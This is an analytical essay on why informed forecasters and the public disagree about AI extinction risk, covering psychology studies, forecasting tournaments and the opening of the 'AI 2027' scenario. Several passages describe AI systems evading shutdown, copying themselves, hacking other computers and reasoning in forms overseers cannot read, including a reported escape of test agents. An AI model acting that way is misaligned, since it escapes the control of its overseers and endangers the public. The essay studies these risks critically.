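Science fiction also influences the people who build AI. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) argues that writers such as Isaac Asimov and William Gibson have given several generations of scientists and engineers their ideas, and that some universities use science fiction to teach computer science. Grba worries that fiction can make a concept seem established before anyone has shown it is valid. He is hostile to most speculation about AI, and he doesn't measure how much fiction has changed anyone's forecasts. But the history of the singularity fits his account, since Vinge, who popularised the term, was a novelist as well as a computer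 scientist. Futurists have had more practice than the students at imagining good futures, but that doesn't make their hopes or fears more probable, since adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to be right.

### After ChatGPT

In the first wave, several students said their only experience of AI was with assistants such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. Films were often their main source of ideas. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney and relied more on that experience. They talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair decisions by algorithms.

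Some students thought a fluent chatbot made the films more plausible, while others felt that using one had shown them how much the films exaggerate. Opinions about creativity changed more clearly. In 2021 many students assumed that robots would not match human creativity in the foreseeable future. Image generators and ChatGPT reached the public within about a year, and by the second wave that confidence had mostly gone. Some students worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

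Experience with AI gave the students new material for their good futures, but many still found it hard to imagine the future. Those who started from the tools they knew tended to describe futures close to the present. That method might work for next year, but it is a poor way to picture the world in fifty or a hundred years.

Sixty interviews with students are not enough to establish how common any of these views is among Hungarians, let alone Americans. All the participants were university students aged 23 or younger. The two waves consisted of different people, so some of the change may come from who took part, and much besides AI changed in those three years. Both waves also took place before AI agents could do a day's programming. The students' nationality may matter less than it seems, because they drew on the same Hollywood films that Americans watch, and none mentioned specifically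 Hungarian science fiction.

### Explanations from other fields

Writers on AI risk often use psychology to explain why the public expects less from AI than futurists do, but they have taken most of their explanations from other fields. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by communications specialists, applies exponential growth bias and the avoidance of thoughts of death to AI, but cites research on other subjects for both. The case for the absurdity heuristic rests mainly on historical examples, and the leading experiments on human extinction do not specify AI as the cause. The exception is psychological distance, which two political scientists have tested on beliefs about AI and jobs.

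All of these explanations describe people in general, so they should apply to futurists too, and a writer who finds a bias only in people who disagree with him probably hasn't looked carefully enough for it in others.

### When a claim sounds absurd

People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they know. Yudkowsky suggested in a 2007 blog post that the absurdity heuristic is the reverse of this: a claim seems improbable when it doesn't resemble anything familiar. By this heuristic, a machine that thinks seems as improbable as an egg that unscrambles itself. The heuristic usually works, because most dropped objects do fall. It fails for a helium balloon, though anyone who knows the physics can calculate that the balloon will rise. Yudkowsky argued that it also fails for long-range forecasts, because the familiar features of the world change within fifty years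 even though the laws of physics do not.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer who faced a fraud charge in 1913. His accusers cited his "absurd" claim that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years. Engineers sent a voice across the Atlantic by radio two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd would have done better to say "I don't know".

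Readers objected that he had picked predictions that came true. A simple scoring rule shows how much this matters. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one of them comes true. Each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what happened, so higher is better.

Gave each prediction 1 per cent: 0.99⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.009
Gave each prediction 10 per cent: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039
Gave each prediction 50 per cent: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

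The forecaster who said 1 per cent did about four times worse than the one who said 10 per cent, but nine times better than the one who said 50 per cent. Saying 1 per cent is worse than saying 50 per cent only if about 15 per cent or more of absurd-sounding predictions come true. Yudkowsky's examples show that some have come true, but not what share.

The Budapest interviews offer only weak support for the absurdity heuristic. If the students had applied its strongest form, far more than six would have rejected science fiction outright. But putting a machine uprising two centuries away has much the same practical effect as calling it absurd.

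Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the suggestion that people should stop investigating when an answer seems obvious and wait for others to challenge them. He calls this a coward's way out. It would work especially badly for futurists, whose friends tend to find the same things obvious. Dismissing whatever sounds absurd can also mislead futurists. Someone who works with AI agents every day may find an ordinary 2040 absurd and dismiss it as quickly as other people dismiss superintelligence.

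### Straight lines through curves

Exponential growth bias is easiest to see in an example. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every seven months. Five years contain 60 ÷ 7, or about 8.6, such periods. If the quantity keeps doubling, it grows to this multiple of its starting value:

2^(60/7) ≈ 380

Someone who instead adds the starting amount every seven months gets this:

1 + 60/7 ≈ 9.6

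The second answer is about forty times too small. But at seven months both methods give exactly the same result, so people can't detect the mistake from early experience.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, studied this bias in Americans in the second half of March 2020, when known infections were doubling about every three days. In the first of three studies, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had not simply played down the epidemic. They underestimated its growth by 46 per cent.

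In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. One group first made estimates for four dates in between, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173 per cent higher than those of people who forecast only the final number, and they were more willing to support social distancing. In the second study, a three-sentence reminder that the number kept doubling had also reduced the bias and increased support.

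Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and his colleagues suspected that their own attempt worked because the epidemic was constantly in the news and threatened people personally. A similar exercise about AI might have less effect on people who don't feel threatened by it. The participants also knew which quantity was growing, whereas most people have never seen a chart of AI's abilities. The nurse who expects little from AI may not be picturing a growth curve at all. If she saw such a chart, she could reasonably doubt that a 380-fold rise in a laboratory measure would change her hospital by as much.

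Education does not remove the bias. Schonger and Sele (2021) found it in a highly educated sample whose members were aware of it.

Futurists are more likely to make the opposite mistake of trusting a curve too much. They may understand how doubling works without knowing how long it will continue. If the doubling time in the example is really ten months, the quantity grows 64-fold in five years. If growth stops after four doublings, it grows only 16-fold. A prediction of 380-fold growth would be too high by a factor of about 6 in the first case and 24 in the second.

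### Futures that seem far away

The Budapest students put the worst outcomes a century or two away, and Vicsek and Pinter suggest that this distance makes people less inclined to act now. They draw on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem unlikely, far off in time or space, or remote from themselves. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and celebration, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. On this theory, a machine takeover in 2150 would remain a vague idea that doesn't seem to call for action now.

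A replication with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions has cast doubt on the theory's central claim. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of everyday actions, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. In the original study of distance in time, the near and distant groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. In the replication, they differed by 0.08. The effects of distance in space and of likelihood were also close to zero. The effect of social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it disappeared when the team controlled for how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

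*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply defending the theory, attributes the replication's results to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also presents a reanalysis and a new experiment, both of which show an effect of distance in time. So the effect may exist, but one so difficult to detect seems unlikely to explain much of the difference between futurists and the public.

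The test on AI also gave the theory little support. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment on 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Participants read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations in 2026, 2030 or 2060, except for a control group, which read no forecast. An earlier date generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, or more willing to support retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the forecasts raised concern about unemployment somewhat but did not change the policies people wanted.

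According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible. This seems plausible, because participants answered in March 2024, when few can have expected mass automation within two years. The experiment did not measure credibility, though, and the three forecasts' effects may not have differed reliably. It also concerned jobs, so an early date for extinction might have a different effect.

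The students may have put disaster far away because they already thought it unlikely, in which case their disbelief caused the distance rather than the reverse. The theory also has trouble explaining futurists, since some of them devote their careers to outcomes they place decades or centuries ahead. If distance does make people think abstractly, it might explain why some futurists describe the purposes of a future economy and forget the builders and regulators who would have to put it in place.

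### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and his colleagues argue that talk of extinction fails because people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that culture and self-esteem protect people from their fear of dying. According to the theory, a reminder of death weakens that protection, and people respond by defending their beliefs and their group until the fear fades. On this account, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then make them reject the message. *Not so terrifying after all?* outlines the theory and reports several failed replications.

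The theory requires two steps, and the evidence is stronger for the first. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested that step with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and confirmed that a reminder of death can bring death-related thoughts to mind, especially when those thoughts are measured immediately. The second step, on which the claim about AI messages depends, is that such thoughts make people defend their worldview. A classic 1994 experiment found that Americans who wrote about their own death became more favourable to an essay praising the United States. For *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with 2,220 people and could not reproduce the effect, with or without help from the original team.

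The students in Budapest readily described mass death. This is weak evidence against the idea that people avoid thinking about it, because the students were describing films, and many had in mind disasters that would happen after their own deaths. A better test would measure whether people reject a forecast of extinction more often than an equally improbable forecast in which nobody dies.

Trippenbach and his colleagues suggest that people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to face such messages. They may be, or they may just have found the arguments convincing. If terror management theory is right, it should apply to them too. People who think about extinction every day might cling to whatever makes their lives feel meaningful or permanent, such as the hope of living on as software or the belief that they are helping to save the world. This is speculative, as is applying the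 theory to everyone else.

### How bad extinction would be

People might agree about the chance of extinction and still disagree about how much worse it would be than other disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between the first two, but he thought it was between the last two, because only extinction destroys the whole human future.

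Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction with a catastrophe of unspecified cause. They lowered the share of people killed from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put "no catastrophe" first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The table gives the share of this group who chose the second difference, which means that they considered extinction uniquely bad.

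| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

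Parfit was right about the public. The other versions suggest that this is because people think first about the victims, and 80 per cent of humanity is already an enormous number. When the victims were zebras, more people considered the survival of the species. The sterility version had a similar effect in Britain, but the smaller increase in America was not statistically significant. Reminding participants about the long term also made a difference, so many had apparently not considered it.

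The utopia version had the largest effect. It described a good future worth protecting, which the students in Budapest had struggled to imagine, so the two findings may be linked. In an earlier study of 183 Americans, Schubert and his colleagues found that participants expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and that those who expected a better one considered extinction worse. People who can imagine only small improvements, such as a tidier kitchen, may therefore see extinction as a smaller loss. Neither team tested this connection directly.

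The experiment measured values, so it can't explain why people think extinction by AI is unlikely. Many people don't think extinction from all causes combined is especially unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from between 2022 and 2024 in which the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. The American figure is close to the 6 per cent the paper cites from a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. The American and Chinese samples were small and recruited online, and participants may have had nuclear war or climate change in mind as much as AI.

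The participants gave extinction a lower priority than one might expect from those numbers. When Coleman and his colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of government and society. When another group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the first survey, the median American said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30 per cent for the issue to deserve top priority.

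Coleman and his colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They asked some participants how likely an event that would kill a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for extinction, a median of 9.5 per cent instead of 20, but they gave it no more priority over other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences. This did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction either, and it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood from 12 per cent to 5. Many of them may have cared more about people who are suffering now, which learning to multiply would not change.

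Schubert and his colleagues surveyed only 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, and recruited them for that commitment. Their answers can't show whether they took up the cause because they already saw extinction as uniquely bad or learned to see it that way from others in the movement. Disagreeing with the public about this is not an error, but it may make it easier to misjudge the chance of extinction. Someone who places enormous value on the long-term future will want to act whether that chance is 1 per cent or 20, and so has less reason to find out which is closer.

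## When informed people argue and still disagree: two forecasting experiments

Hardly anyone has eighty hours to spend on the case for AI risk. If someone paid the nurse to read it, question its advocates and write out her objections, she might end up agreeing with the futurists, or she might understand them well and still think they were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments relevant to this question. The participants were experts and superforecasters, so a lack of information explains much less of their disagreement than it might of the public's.

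### Four months of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases, forecast threats to humanity and argued about them in teams. Forecasters who correctly predict extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute wanted to know whether people with these skills turn out to be more reliable forecasters.

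The table gives the median estimate of each risk by 2100. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts specialize in that row's subject.

| Risk by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
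| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from a general sense of how dangerous the world is, which arguments about AI were unlikely to change.

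Few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were, which is harder to excuse.

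The estimates are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their answers were about six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, but the tournament had not tested this. The 5 per cent chance of extinction that the median American gave Coleman and his colleagues might also have been very different if they had asked for odds.

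Several participants blamed the format. One remembered teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and feedback that arrived so late that people no longer clearly remembered the reasons for their original forecasts. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup, so the disagreement was partly between the futurists' community and outsiders.

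Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

### Eighty hours on one question

The institute tested that objection in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.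 Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended many of them, and Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

The organisers asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series, and most of them attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

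The participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than usual because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably under machines they can never remove.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had lowered their estimates because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. Another did so after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. So the news probably narrowed the gap as much as the sceptics' arguments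 did.

When Rosenberg and his colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median sceptic said 1 per cent and the median concerned participant 32 per cent. This suggests the sceptics were not just counting on a few people surviving in remote places.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. At the end, participants wrote down the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the opposing case closely matched the one its opponents wrote. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants consider the control of advanced AI an unsolved problem and distrust the companies' incentives. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics see extinction as the last step in a long chain of unlikely events. A person can repeat an argument without fully appreciating it, but Alexander's objection looks weaker than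 it did after the tournament. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

### What either side would need to see

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. They and the organisers suggested about 250 questions, most of which would be answered by 2030. The most promising was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from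 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The effect is small partly for mathematical reasons. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and says that a certain discovery would raise it to 1 per cent. If q is the chance of that discovery, then:

q × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so q ≤ 10%

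A sceptic therefore has to regard any very alarming discovery as unlikely, or else be alarmed already.

Since then, OpenAI's test agents have escaped onto the internet and broken into other companies. This may or may not meet the exact terms of the METR question, but it is close to the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said would move them more than theory. However, the median sceptic expected a yes to raise their estimate only to 1 per cent, which would still leave the two sides about twentyfold apart.

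The groups also trusted different people. The concerned participants would learn a great deal if three out of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from this. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters, and the concerned group would learn much less from that. Each side treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence only when it came from people whose reasoning it already respected.

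The two groups also disagreed about explosive growth, on which much of Karnofsky's argument depends. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. Every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, some of them because it would show that people can control powerful AI.

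### The same fears on different dates

The sceptics also expected a future very different from the present. They gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers then asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

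| At least one of these outcomes (median) | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups seem to disagree much less about risk over the whole millennium, which the concerned group puts at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. This is partly because the category is broad enough to include quite different fears. For the period before 2100, the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group that people would misuse AI in ways that make life miserable (4 per cent against 2), but a much lower chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction (0.02 per cent against 12). The sceptics' figures also add up to about 110 per cent, which can happen with medians but suggests that the figures are only rough.

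The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never. Sceptics expected this to happen long after AI overtakes people at most mental work, because important tasks would still need humans, robotics would progress slowly, and societies might decide not to use the technology. They considered rule by machines a serious possibility for their distant descendants, but the two groups would still give a government very different advice on what to do about AI this decade.

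### Which claim is the strange one

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will be gone within eighty. They argued that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future usually fail. The concerned participants found it more extraordinary to suppose that people could build something much smarter than themselves and live safely beside it. They argued that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents. Karnofsky and his critics had the same dispute over the burden of proof.

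Each side could support its starting point with the same arithmetic. Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong, and each has an even chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6 per cent

If survival instead requires four things to go right, each with an even chance, the same calculation gives humanity a 6 per cent chance of surviving. One of the concerned participants called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

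Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if every item on the list is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier items hold. Both lists tend to break these rules. A sceptic may treat "nobody can stop the AI" and "the AI is able to kill everyone" as independent, although an AI that nobody can stop is much more likely to be able to kill everyone. A worried person may say that survival requires a technical solution, careful companies and strong regulation, when an effective ban would be enough without a technical solution or careful companies.

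The comparison with large mammals is also incomplete, because people design AI systems, train them on human behaviour and test them before release, while mammoths had no such influence over the humans who hunted them. Several sceptics made a similar point when they argued that AI systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values. The concerned participants answered that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the motives behind it, and might act very differently in new circumstances.

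### The first answers come in

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
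| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts came closer, with an average probability two and a half times that of the superforecasters. The experts had expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, while the superforecasters had expected one in 2035.

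When the probabilities in each column are multiplied together, the experts' product is about 65 times larger, which is a rough measure of how strongly the results favour them. This exaggerates their advantage because it treats the four results as independent. The results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, since they all reflect the rapid improvement of large language models.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Anyone who expected all technology to move fast would have done well on AI and badly on climate. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than formulas that assumed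 no change or extended current trends.

The 2022 forecasts look even more cautious now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved with AI, in November 2026, and recent models can finish week-long tasks. The experts gave a 9 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent. That question is still open, but 1 per cent now looks hard to defend. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel, who may not be the same people, expected somewhat faster progress than its experts did. AI's results seem to have changed superforecasters' views after four months of argument had failed to.

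The experts' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate than the superforecasters', but faster progress would only partly close the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters said that their estimate of extinction by AI would more than quadruple if artificial general intelligence or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. That would raise it from 0.38 per cent to a little over 1.5 per cent, about half the experts' figure.

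The rest of the disagreement is about things that mathematics scores don't measure, so a model winning a gold medal does little to resolve it. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century. They doubted that it would acquire goals that lead to human extinction, that it could kill everyone, and that societies would fail to react in time.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about real events and their estimates of long-term risks. Accuracy in predicting other participants' forecasts did show a pattern that had seemed to favour the sceptics, since the people who were best at it gave lower estimates of every risk. Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less, so nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts 75 years ahead.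 Humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't show that a 3 per cent estimate of extinction was too high, because someone who gave that estimate also expected survival.

### Who learns about the danger

Survey evidence suggests that knowledge does matter. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined why leading AI researchers differ so much. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of that hypothesis or knew only its name. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe,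 and Field suggests that people communicating about AI safety should begin by explaining the concepts.

However, people choose what to study. A researcher who fears AI is more likely to read about instrumental convergence than one who finds the fear silly. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came through a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, to which he also belonged. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worried people need more technical training. Respondents unfamiliar with safety ideas were not always indifferent either, since 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic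 risks.

Asking the same people before and after they hear the arguments avoids part of this problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered counterarguments. Of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The arguments can evidently raise newcomers' estimates, at least on the evening they hear them. But the audience had chosen to attend, its median estimate was already around 50 per cent, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried, which doesn't fit Field's result.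 The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration changed their estimate by 0.02 percentage points after eighty hours, with capable opponents on both sides.

### How far to bend towards common opinion

If knowing the arguments does not produce agreement, people with unusual beliefs have to decide how much weight to give other people's disbelief. In a 2013 essay, *Common Sense as a Prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, proposed believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Their existing opinion is the starting point, and your own arguments are evidence that may shift it. The coalition should be narrower than the whole public but much broader than a circle of like-minded friends. If your arguments don't persuade sensible people with a different outlook, the arguments are probably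 weaker than you think.

By that test, the adversarial collaboration went badly for the concerned group, who had two months to persuade careful, numerate outsiders and barely changed their minds. The sceptics did not persuade their opponents either, but those opponents came from a much narrower circle.

Yudkowsky made the best-known case against this sort of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that respected people can be wrong for years when nothing rewards them for being right, and that an outsider can sometimes tell when this is so. His main example was the Bank of Japan, which he thought had badly hurt the country by keeping money too tight. He took the bank's later change of policy as vindication. His argument is fair, but nobody in either camp has had any feedback on their predictions about extinction, so it is a reason to trust common opinion less, not to trust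 Yudkowsky's more.

Beckstead's rule also depends on who counts as trustworthy, and the two groups in the collaboration would have listed very different people. Common opinion also changes. Many sensible people in 2013 would have called it fanciful to expect AI to prove famous theorems by 2026, and someone who deferred to them completely would have learned late that they were wrong. And if everyone defers, the consensus no longer reflects the independent judgment that makes it worth consulting. One way around this is to keep two estimates, one based on your own reading of the arguments and another that allows for what other people think, and to say which one you are giving.

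Even someone who wants to give both camps equal weight has to decide how. The simple average of their final medians, 20 and 0.12 per cent, is about 10 per cent. Many forecasters prefer to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives a much lower figure:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7 per cent

One of the sceptics thought such differences should not affect policy, writing that the chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity was "too damn high" whether it was 1 per cent or 25. That is a good argument for precautions that sacrifice little compared with the harm they might prevent. A worldwide halt to AI development would sacrifice much more, including any cures the technology might have brought, and is much easier to justify if the risk is 10 per cent than if it is 1.7.

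## A detailed scenario meets a sceptical public: "AI 2027"

A figure such as 1.7 per cent doesn't show how the catastrophe would happen. In April 2025 five writers tried to describe this month by month in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was taking unacceptable risks. Eli Lifland was a top-ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who had criticised the extinction tournament, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

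The AI 2027 team wrote about the months up to mid-2025, asked what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They used trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends. They were much less certain about 2027, when they expected AI to start speeding up its own development, and thought events might move up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

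Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with him on most questions about AI's future, but they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the 2021 scenario's technical predictions proved "eerily accurate". Its predictions about society were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded.

### From ordering burritos to killing everyone

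The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 its AI agents can order a burrito, but they bungle many tasks. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 has sped up the company's progress on algorithms by 50 per cent, so it achieves in a week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. The safety team finds that it could probably hack into other computers, copy itself there and avoid detection if it tried. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February.

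Two breakthroughs follow in March. One lets the model reason in long lists of numbers instead of written words. These lists can carry perhaps a thousand times as much information, but people can't read them. The other is a way of training a model on its own best work. The model uses a lot of computing power to find a better answer than it would normally give, and OpenBrain trains a new model to produce such answers quickly, then repeats the process. The result is Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. But research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments take time and each extra programmer helps less than the one before.

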